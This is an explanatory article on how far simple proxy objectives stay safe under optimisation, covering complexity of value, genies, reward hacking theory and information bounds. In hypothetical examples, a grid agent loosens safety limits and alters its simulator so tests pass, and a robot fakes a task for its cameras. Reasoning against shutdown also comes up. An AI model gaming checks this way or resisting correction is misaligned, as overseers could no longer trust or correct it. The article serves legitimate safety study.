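# How far simple, precisely specified AI objectives stay safe

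## What a simple, bounded objective is

A simple, bounded objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes few words to state and that the system can finish. AI safety researchers discuss such objectives as a substitute for writing down everything people value and building a system to pursue all of it, which is much harder. If nobody can describe everything that matters, it may be better to ask for a small, precise piece of work. But a small objective leaves nearly everything out, and a system that pursues it hard enough, for long enough or with enough freedom of action may damage what it leaves out. The practical problem is knowing beforehand how much pursuit is too much.

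### The basic terms

Suppose someone who has fallen behind on her email tells a program to reduce her unread messages to zero. The number of unread messages is the program's *objective*, the measure it uses to rank possible outcomes. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, such as answering invitations, filing receipts and leaving letters from friends for her. She wants to miss nothing that matters, offend nobody and keep her private affairs private, and she could name many other wishes if asked. All of these wishes, including the unstated ones, make up the *true objective*. The count of unread messages is a *proxy objective*, which only partly matches the true objective.

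On most days, the program deals with the mail, the count falls and the owner is better off. But the count falls much faster if the program marks every message as read, deletes the whole inbox or blocks everyone who writes. Whether it arrives at such options depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a system searches for and favours options that score high on its objective. A program that chooses among a few familiar ways of sorting mail will probably never block a sender. A program that ranks every available command by its effect on the count may well do so. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) ties optimisation pressure to how aggressively a system searches against whatever evaluates it, and treats the gap between score and real quality as a property of the proxy rather than of anyone's intent.

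Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give these terms a mathematical form. In simplified notation, let M be the proxy score of an outcome and V its true value. Each policy leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, and those probabilities depend on the environment. A very capable agent that knows its environment picks the policy with the highest expected M, while the people concerned care about expected V. To describe a milder agent, they let it choose a probability distribution P over policies so as to maximise

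λ · E[M] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ is a reference distribution over policies that use no information about the environment or about what people want, and KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. When λ is close to zero, the second term dominates and the agent behaves much like the reference. As λ grows, the proxy comes to dominate, so λ is the optimisation pressure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states the same idea as a budget, under which the system may do whatever raises its proxy score as long as its divergence from a trusted base policy stays below a number K.

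A proxy that has tracked the true objective well so far may still not be safe to maximise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a positive correlation between a proxy M and the true value V describes the outcomes in some reference set of cases. Maximisation selects among policies, including ones nobody had tried when the correlation was measured, and the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. The paper adds that some proxies never become harmful and that more optimisation does not always lower true value. The result depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

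These definitions do not address a second gap, between the objective used in training and what the trained system pursues. Engineers usually train a system towards an objective instead of installing the objective in it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the trained system does not exactly satisfy the training objective, which was itself at best a proxy. Even a flawlessly written objective would therefore not settle what the finished system pursues.

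### Simple, crisp and bounded

People who recommend modest objectives often have several different properties in mind at once. An objective is *simple* if a short statement can specify it completely to a machine without human background knowledge. It is *crisp* if a definite test can check whether the system has fulfilled it. It is *bounded* if a finite amount of effort achieves it fully, after which more effort adds nothing. The email program's objective could have any one of these properties without the other two.

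| Objective for the email program | Simple | Crisp | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send as many replies as possible | yes | no | no |
| Keep all mail, for as long as the account exists, in line with two thousand machine-checkable filing rules | no | yes | no |
| Write the owner's sister one letter that mends their quarrel | no | no | yes |
| Have no unread messages at noon on Friday | yes | yes | yes |

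A program can count replies, but no test can show that the count has reached its maximum, and one more reply always raises the score. The filing rules are long, and the work continues as long as mail keeps arriving, but a script can check at any moment whether the rules hold. The letter to the sister sounds like a short task only because a human reader already knows what sisters and quarrels are. Specifying it for a machine would take a good part of the family's history. The task is finished once the quarrel is over, though no definite test can establish that it is.

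The objective in the last row is simple, crisp and bounded, and deleting the inbox on Friday morning fulfils it perfectly. None of these properties makes up for what the objective omits, but each is useful. People can read a short objective in full, a definite test settles disputes about success, and a finishing point removes one reason to keep going, although a system with a goal it can finish may still find reasons not to stop.

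### Complexity of value

The owner could try to close the gap by telling the program everything she wants, but according to the complexity-of-value thesis, that would take an enormous amount of text. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), states the thesis in terms of algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The thesis holds that if a system has to do acceptably good things without consulting humans further, its preferences must contain a large amount of data, more than a one-page goal could hold.

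Arbital limits the thesis to "non-meta" goals, which have the form "the one true goal is X" and are coded in directly. The thesis does not rule out short instructions that refer the AI back to people, such as to learn what humans value from examples or to ask when a case is unclear.

The argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, just distribution, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues that shortening the list by treating some items as means to others works only while the AI system is weak. For example, freedom makes people happier, so a system that cares only about happiness and can change the world only slightly might add some freedom. A powerful system with the same objective could get more happiness by creating a great many brains set to maximum happiness,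 without giving anyone freedom.

A few principles of factual inquiry, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence, work equally well for finding fruit trees and for working out the orbits of planets, so skill at some factual questions carries over to others. If values have no similar core of general principles, good conduct on three kinds of moral problem is weak evidence of good conduct on a fourth.

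Arbital divides the thesis into three claims. Value contains many independent facts (intrinsic complexity), no clever principle compresses them (incompressibility), and a nearly complete specification may secure almost none of the value (fragility). Frankena's list makes the first claim plausible. The case for incompressibility is weaker. Most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress, but that is a fact about random strings, and the dispute is over whether human values resemble one. Arbital concedes that there is no central demonstration. The case for fragility rests mostly on illustration. A system that has learned everything about a good life except that somebody must be there to experience it could produce a world worth nothing. This example shows that some omissions are fatal but not how many are, and a simple objective can survive many harmless omissions.

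The most familiar illustration is older and comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. A person in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome comes about. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user defines the wish as distance, making a reset less likely the farther the mother is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which scores very well by this measure. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

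Each patch to the wish removes one path and leaves the rest. The wish sounded safe because a person who hears it rules out plans with terrible results without noticing. Yudkowsky also cites some early biologists who expected that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." This is persuasive for an Outcome Pump, which has practically unlimited optimisation pressure and unlimited actions, but we can't infer from the story alone how a weaker device with fewer options would behave.

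In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story's thesis concerns how much a designer has to get into what the system pursues. He rejects the common reading that it predicts machines would fail to understand human values, and regards it as obviously false that a superintelligent machine would struggle to predict what people value. A con artist may know a victim's wishes in detail without serving them. Good understanding could still help with the problem of writing values down, because a model that reliably and legibly judged any outcome could replace a written specification. Designers would then have to make a system act on those judgements and keep the judgements accurate when the system searches for outcomes that score well on them.

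### Sovereigns and genies

If values are complex, a designer can try to build a system that pursues all of them, or one with a more limited objective. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first kind a *sovereign* and the second a *genie*. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range aims. A genie receives a command, carries it out and waits for the next. The email program that clears a backlog on Friday and then waits is a genie. If it had a standing mandate to run the owner's correspondence, it would be a sovereign, though one with limited scope. Katja Grace writes in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), that the line between the two is fine, and that an AI that works in an office and never takes over anything is also a sovereign.

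Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends that the sovereign learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection, and nobody proposes to write those values in by hand. Even perfect learning may leave a problem. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* points out that a single utility function, which ranks all outcomes by one number, runs into difficulty when several independent objectives do not reduce to one another, and it links this difficulty to impossibility theorems in ethics. On that view, the length of a full description of human values is only part of the problem.

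Yudkowsky's version of the genie is the *task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system able to work across most fields). It carries out short-term goals that its users identify, and does no open-ended planning of its own. Its defenders think that a description of one task, done safely, is probably much shorter than a description of everything people value. They also expect the user to be present throughout, so the system can ask questions before and during the work. The email program, for example, can ask whether to get rid of the four hundred newsletters. However, Grace notes that a system that is wrong about the user's values, and does not know where it is wrong, cannot point out the detail that would have alarmed the user.

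The other main advantage is a smaller search. A limited task needs only limited powers, so Arbital's *Limited AGI* advises "don't run the search", rather than running a vast search and making sure that it returns the right answer. Arbital's *Minimality principle* applies the same idea to plans, saying that builders of the first very advanced AI should prefer the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the system, even if another plan involves fewer physical actions that look risky. In routine work, for example, the system would look for strategies within one field. Searches across every field would be rare, visible to the programmers and dependent on their permission. *Limited AGI* acknowledges that such limits are hard to impose because a general system has no separate modules for cars and planes that an engineer could set to different strengths.

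Giving an AI a limited task can still leave a good deal to human judgement. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and to *just* do that. The word "just" implies that the system should not fill the universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case some of it is a car, or use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper. It also implies that the system should not run over people in its way, and that it and any machines it has built should stop when someone presses the abort button.

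Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies under the same text that the system can learn most of this. It would treat the user's order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve, and it would learn to avoid plans with huge side effects because users would reject them. He also describes a case from a colleague's work on robots. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot held it far from the slot, positioned so that it looked to the robot's cameras as if it were inside. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints seems to have fixed the problem. The case slightly supports both men, because the loophole appeared in a very small task and a small correction seems to have closed it.

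They disagree about whether there are simple and reliable ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones when the task itself is simple. If there are, a genie avoids most of the difficulty that complexity of value creates. It avoids much less if even "paint the cars" or "pause when somebody presses the button" needs a large part of human values to be safe. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both designs. He thinks the full set of values is too strange and complicated to teach at the first attempt. A system that accepts correction without sharing those values seems to him less hopeless but still unworkable, because accepting correction conflicts with the reasoning that makes a general agent effective, such as recognizing that it cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. That argument concerns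 systems powerful enough to transform the world and applies much less to an email program.

### The safe operating range

The dispute about genies is hard to settle in general because "safe" has no meaning until someone states the conditions. The *safe operating range* of an objective is the set of conditions under which pursuing it keeps expected true value at or above a stated floor. The conditions are the strength of optimisation (λ), the actions available to the system (A), the duration of the pursuit (T) and the environment (ρ). In the notation above, for a proxy M and a floor v, the range is every combination (λ, A, T, ρ) for which E[V] ≥ v.

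Search strength, available actions, duration and environment interact. If the email program can file and flag messages but cannot delete, block or send, it can search very hard and still do little harm, since the worst it can do is mark everything as read. If it can use every command, the same search may be ruinous. Mistakes made over an afternoon are easy to fix, but after three years the owner may have stopped looking at her mail. A program that works well on a shop's mailbox may cause a disaster on a hospital's. No single number can therefore describe how hard an objective can safely be pushed, and a limit that engineers find by testing holds only for the actions, duration and environment of the test.

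The range is also always relative to the floor, which somebody has to choose. Marklund and colleagues choose theirs between two reference points, which they illustrate with an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The upper one is the value of the grid under its present human managers, which an AI that does nothing would leave intact. The lower one is the value that remains, on average, when a supremely capable AI maximises an objective with no connection to what anybody wants. They count results below the chosen threshold as catastrophic. (They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an objective that stays above it in the hands of such an AI must contain a prohibitive amount of information.)

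Raising the floor either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged. The email program might stay within range if the floor is "the owner is no worse off than before" and fall outside it if the floor is "she never misses a message from her doctor", so two people who agree about everything the program does can still disagree about whether it is safe. They can also disagree about whether the average is the right measure. Marklund and colleagues use expected value, but a system's average can stay above the floor even when one run in a thousand ends far below it. Anyone who cannot accept that one run has to apply the floor to the worst case, or to all but a stated fraction of cases, which gives a narrower range.

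## How an objective that leaves things out turns harmful

The email program did harm by finding commands that nobody meant it to use. An incomplete objective can also do harm in a more ordinary way, when a system moves money, time or attention from the things its objective omits to the things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this process mathematically. Under certain conditions, the shift first makes people better off and later makes them worse off without limit.

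### The model

The model describes the state of the world, s, as a list of L numbers called attributes, one for each thing that people care about. True value, U(s), rises with each attribute if the others stay the same. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Past a certain point, nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

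The designers cannot list every attribute, so they give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system starts from the present state, changes it continuously and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the system works. It is neither hostile to people nor built to respond to what they want.

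Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy that the system optimises includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeated the calculation for every pair of attributes, and true value eventually fell below its starting level each time.

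Suppose the system settles in a final state where community well-being is still above its lower bound. Reducing well-being slightly would free resources that the system could spend on revenue. That would raise the proxy score, so this state could not be final. The same argument applies to every omitted attribute, so if the process settles at all, each of them ends at its lower bound. This is not necessarily a disaster, since people may care very little about the omitted attributes or the lower bounds may be quite comfortable. Whether it is a disaster depends on how true value changes along the way.

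### Two attributes and 100 units

With two attributes, we can calculate the turning point exactly. Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends *a* hours on new patients and *b* hours on following up old ones. True value is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), so each extra hour on an activity adds less than the one before. The proxy measures only *a*. The clinic starts with 20 hours for new patients and 80 for follow-up, and a scheduling system moves hours from follow-up to new patients.

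| a | b | True value | Change in true value per further hour moved (initial rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 | +0.04 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 | −0.04 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | −0.99 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 | −9.99 |

The first thirty hours increase true value, because the clinic had been neglecting new patients. True value peaks at the even split and returns to its starting level at a = 80. After that it falls faster and faster, without limit as b approaches zero. If the floor is the clinic's starting value, the safe operating range runs from a = 20 to a = 80. With a lower floor of 7.0, the system could continue to about a = 87.

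So a system that always stopped at 80 would be safe, even though its objective ignores half of what matters. But the proxy score can't be used to find that stopping point, because it rises by one for every hour moved, both before and after 80. Finding it requires knowing how much follow-up is worth. If follow-up counts twice as much, so that true value is ln(a) + 2 ln(b), the clinic is back at its starting level at about a = 49. If it counts half as much, the safe range extends to about a = 97. If it counts four times as much, the clinic's original split was already the best possible, and every hour moved does harm.

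Someone who doesn't know exactly how much follow-up matters, but is sure that it counts at most twice as much as new patients, can still let the system run to a = 48 and be certain that the clinic is no worse off than before. The system may then stop too early. The clinic misses only a tiny gain if the two activities matter equally, since 48 is almost the best split, but a larger one if follow-up matters very little.

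### When value first rises and then falls

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the turning point in terms of an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much true value changes when the system spends one more unit of resources on it. The formula is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the clinic, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. They start at 0.05 and 0.0125, so an hour is at first worth four times as much with a new patient. Both are 0.02 when the hours are split evenly.

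Many proxies raise true value at first, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee this only for some of them. The proxy must contain the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the start and give them the same weight they have in true value. The system must also be *efficient*, meaning that it takes resources from omitted attributes only to spend them on included ones and wastes nothing. The main technical conditions are that U is concave (each extra unit adds no more value than the last) and C is convex (each extra unit takes at least as many resources as the last). Under these and the remaining technical conditions, they prove that there is a neighbourhood around the starting state in which every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the particular U and C.

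The unlimited fall requires that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. More precisely, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, meaning here that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition: it holds if the attributes contribute separately to value and to cost, each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive number.

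The other requirement is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both requirements hold, then for any level of true value, however low, there is a lower bound low enough that maximising the proxy brings true value to that level or below. This holds for every optimisation method and every incomplete proxy in the model, provided the score rises with each attribute it includes. If the compactness condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which the result does not hold. The clinic differs slightly from the formal model, in which attributes can fall towards minus infinity, but its logarithm has the same effect as b nears zero.

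### Two remedies and what they assume

The simpler remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy equals the true value function with those attributes frozen, the two agree in every state the system can reach, so optimising the proxy cannot make things worse. Penalties on side effects are meant to approximate this. However, the system would have to leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult to do robustly. Freezing can also rule out all improvement, because gains can then come only from unused resources or from trades among the included attributes. With b fixed at 80 and all 100 hours in use, the clinic can never give new patients more than 20 hours.

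The other remedy is for people to change the proxy objective as the work goes on. At regular intervals they check what the system has done, then keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. This doesn't help if they assume the worst about the system, because between two checks it could destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. Under that assumption, switching the system off immediately gives the best guarantee.

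Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system again. At each check, people put the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy, and true value keeps rising until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. In the clinic, people would leave *a* in the proxy until the split was even and then stop. This works only if people know the sensitivities, the system changes the world slowly relative to how often they check, and it does not interfere with their ability to correct it.

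In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state. At each check, people put only the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the system holds everything else fixed. The clinic has only two attributes, so its proxy would include both and would be the true objective.

The philosopher Sven Neth makes a general version of this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). He objects that changing the proxy in this way requires designers to measure every attribute, at least in principle, and also true value, since sensitivities depend on it. If they could do all that, they would have little reason to use a proxy.

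Neth considers a less demanding rule, to optimise the best available proxy and stop when true value starts to fall. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. In the clinic, they would stop shortly after a = 50. But patients who miss a follow-up appointment may fall ill months later, when a is already past 80, and an epidemic could lower true value for reasons unrelated to the schedule. The rule also depends on being able to switch the system off, which he regards as a hard problem, though arguably more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state.

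### How low the omitted attributes can go

Neth also argues that the theorem about unlimited harm is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough. In his example, the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, and neither can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with no beauty and a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began at x = y = 3, with a value of 6, but a small gain if it began at x = y = 2, with a value of 4.

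Such a bound may occur naturally, but people can also create one. If the law requires the clinic to spend at least 25 hours a week on follow-up, and the system can't get around the law, then a stops at 75 and true value ends at 7.54, above its starting level of 7.38. The crude proxy is then safe at any optimisation pressure. The law does not have to state what follow-up is worth, but whoever sets the minimum has to know enough to make it 20 hours or more.

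Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true value function that has a worst possible level. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can still fail badly above that limit. He proposes another condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy drives omitted attributes to their minimum, so when the condition holds, it must end in a state worse than the present one. The clinic meets the condition if b can fall below 20, but not under the 25-hour law.

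Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states from better to worse, which makes it easier to accept than a condition on precise amounts of value. However, it concerns only where optimisation ends. It can be used to show that a limit exists but not to find it, because it doesn't indicate how soon true value starts to fall.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible true value minus the true value that results from maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is today's true value minus that same result. If follow-up can fall to one hour, the clinic's ideal loss is about 3.2 and its actual loss about 2.8. Under the 25-hour law, the ideal loss is about 0.3 and the actual loss is negative, so the clinic gains. Working out the true objective and pursuing it instead is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is smaller than the ideal loss. It may not be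 worthwhile in a well-protected clinic, where the ideal loss is small.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers only what Neth calls *subset proxies*, which omit some attributes. He points out that a proxy can also go wrong in other ways. It may track something that people don't value in itself but that has been correlated with what they do value. The result about draining omitted attributes extends to this case, because its proof doesn't depend on true value rising with the included attributes. Or the proxy may include everything that matters but in too simple a form, such as the plain sum x + y when the true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights. This last kind has no omitted attribute for the system to drain.

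In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse such complete proxies and, separately, proxies that rarely disagree with true value. They define a *tradeoff proxy* as one that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than people would. Maximising it always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can increase unless another falls. But the system may choose a point on that frontier that people would hate.

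Cross and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 how bad that point can be when the attributes can take only a limited range of values. Let η be any level below the best achievable true value. Some tradeoff proxy brings expected true value down to η or lower in the limit of unlimited optimisation, whatever the method, if and only if the frontier contains a point whose true value is η or less. This condition is necessary because a function that rises with every attribute can reach its maximum only on the frontier. To show that it is sufficient, they take any such point and construct a proxy whose contour line touches the feasible region only there.

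They illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. It was trained to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more. Some tradeoff proxies are maximized at the far end of the frontier, where the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices customer satisfaction completely. This can happen even though the owners wanted a compromise and made sure that the agent valued both things.

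A small error in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the clinic must keep at least one hour for follow-up, and its proxy is 1.01a + b, which counts new patients one per cent more than follow-up. Each hour moved to new patients raises the score slightly, so the system continues to a = 99, where the true value is 4.60. The proxy 2 ln(a) + ln(b) does much better, even though it gives new patients twice the weight of follow-up. It has diminishing returns, like the true objective, so the system stops at a = 67, where the true value is 7.71. Here, getting the form of the objective right matters more than getting the weights right.

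The outcome also depends on the shape of the feasible region. If the fixed limit applied to a² + b² instead of a + b, each further unit of a would require giving up more and more of b, and maximising 1.01a + b would lead to an almost even split. If the two attributes did not compete at all, one state would be best on both, and every tradeoff proxy would lead there. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the region contains a point that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other point, such as a side corner of a suitably tilted rhombus. Cross and colleagues consider such regions possible but unnatural, as they do regions that rule out every partial catastrophe. Most realistic cases would then lie in between, with some bad points on the frontier and some proxies that lead to them.

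A proxy that is close to true value in every feasible state cannot fail in this way. If the two never differ by more than ε, the state that the proxy ranks highest is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, because the proxy can overrate that state by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. A harmful tradeoff proxy must therefore be badly wrong somewhere on the frontier, even if it is accurate in all the states people have seen. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but say explicitly that they have not shown that such proxies are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, and their model contains no assumption about that.

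## Whether the safe region can be specified in advance

Designers who cannot predict which proxy training will produce might instead try to certify an objective as safe before switching the system on, then let the system optimise it as hard as it can. They would need to know something about the true objective, and several researchers have tried to work out how much. Their answers are mostly discouraging, but each depends on assumptions that designers can sometimes avoid.

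### Proxies that never mislead

With an ideal proxy, a higher score would never mean lower true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state of the environment. The value J of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

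J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are *unhackable* over a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Training that keeps raising an unhackable proxy within that set therefore never lowers the true reward, whichever policies it passes through and wherever it stops. This matters because training often ends at a mediocre policy and sometimes jumps suddenly to a very different one.

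Some unhackable proxies are useless. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same score, so there is nothing to optimise. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies as the true objective does, so designers who could certify it would already know the full ranking. A useful simplification would have to lie between these extremes.

Skalse and colleagues give an example in which a proxy objective can safely omit something the designers value. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though two clean rooms are worth more than one. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single included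 room.

Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses a comparison. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy does reverse one, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, though they are worth only 2.5. So the designers need to know roughly how the values compare, but not the exact values.

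### What happens when the robot can toss a coin

These proxies are unhackable only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If it can also decide by tossing a coin, the proxy that mentions the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. If the robot cleans the attic on heads and does nothing else, its average proxy score and average true value are both 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, its proxy score is 0 but the true value is 1. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy despite having a lower true value.

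Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies must be equivalent on that set if it contains an open set. An open set is roughly a region where the probability of every action can vary a little in every direction. The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions, so designers can't avoid this result by studying the environment.

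A policy's *visit counts* record how often it takes each action in each state. Its value is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. If the proxy and the true objective rise fastest in different directions, then from any point inside the region of achievable visit counts, some small step raises one and lowers the other. No such step exists if the directions are the same or either objective is constant.

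Ignoring bad policies doesn't help. The set of policies whose proxy score is within some small margin of the best also contains an open set, and so does the set of almost deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for people's broad values, will always be hackable.

That is less serious than it sounds, because the definition counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. A dishwashing robot's objective is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable objective is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest counting only reversals that reduce true value by more than some amount, or weighting reversals by how likely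 a system is to encounter them.

A floor on true value is also easier to certify than a correct ranking. The cleaning robot ends with the attic and bedroom clean however hard it maximises the proxy for those rooms, and at worst it does not clean the kitchen, so with a floor of 2 the result is safe even though the proxy is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to this idea. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and call it hackable only if maximising it leads to less true value than the reference policy does. This requires just one comparison, but to make it in advance, designers have to know what the maximising policy will do, which is often what they are trying to find out.

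### A finite menu of policies

The result is different if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. In a finite environment, this list could include every policy that never randomises. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that every true reward function then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They find one by gradually changing the true reward function until any further change would reverse the order of two policies. The altered function ranks those two policies equally, so it no longer distinguishes them, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

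*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. This is always the case when there are only two policies, because any two points lie on a line. A proxy that scores the two differently either ranks them as the true objective does or reverses that ranking.

The theorem guarantees very little simplification. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. These can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. In each of the 12, a proxy can treat exactly one pair of policies as equal without becoming trivial, so the designers still have to get five of the six pairwise comparisons right.

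A system that plans ahead can rank policies incorrectly even with a perfect objective, because it also relies on a model of how its actions change the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two such models as *exploitable* if policy π looks better than policy π′ under one model and worse under the other. For large policy sets, the result is much the same as for reward functions: some exploitable reversal is essentially unavoidable. For finite policy sets, the result is worse than for reward functions, because the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy do not guarantee a useful unexploitable model. Limiting a system to a small set of policies can therefore make it safe to simplify the objective, but the system's predictions remain a separate source of error.

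### A floor between two kinds of ignorance

Marklund and colleagues set a minimum expected true value and ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain to keep a very capable agent above that minimum. They do not require the proxy to give a correct ranking. Their theorem concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

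The floor lies between the two reference points described earlier. The upper one, the *contemporary value* V₀, is the best expected value of any policy that contains no information about the environment or what people want. An untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot is one such policy. The robot will probably fall over and lie on the ground, which is useless but does little damage.

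The lower one, the *primordial value*, V̄, is the expected true value when a very capable agent that knows its environment maximises the best reward function containing no information about what people want. In this case the robot is superintelligent, and its objective is an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in. Neither robot knows what people want, but only the second is competent enough to do great harm.

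Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is far above it. Their threshold for catastrophe, V†, lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, inclusive, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true value around V̄.

Marklund and colleagues use an electricity grid to show how a sensible proxy could lead to catastrophe. Suppose an agent maintains the grid's software and must reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which makes outages rarer, and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list.

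### The information bound

To measure how much the proxy must contain, they use *KL divergence*, the measure that appeared earlier as a penalty for departing from a reference policy. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possibilities x, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose a coin follows P and somebody suspects that it follows Q. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average number of bits of evidence against the suspicion that each toss provides. It is zero if the distributions are identical. For coins that land heads with probability p and b, it is

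p · log₂(p / b) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p) / (1 − b))

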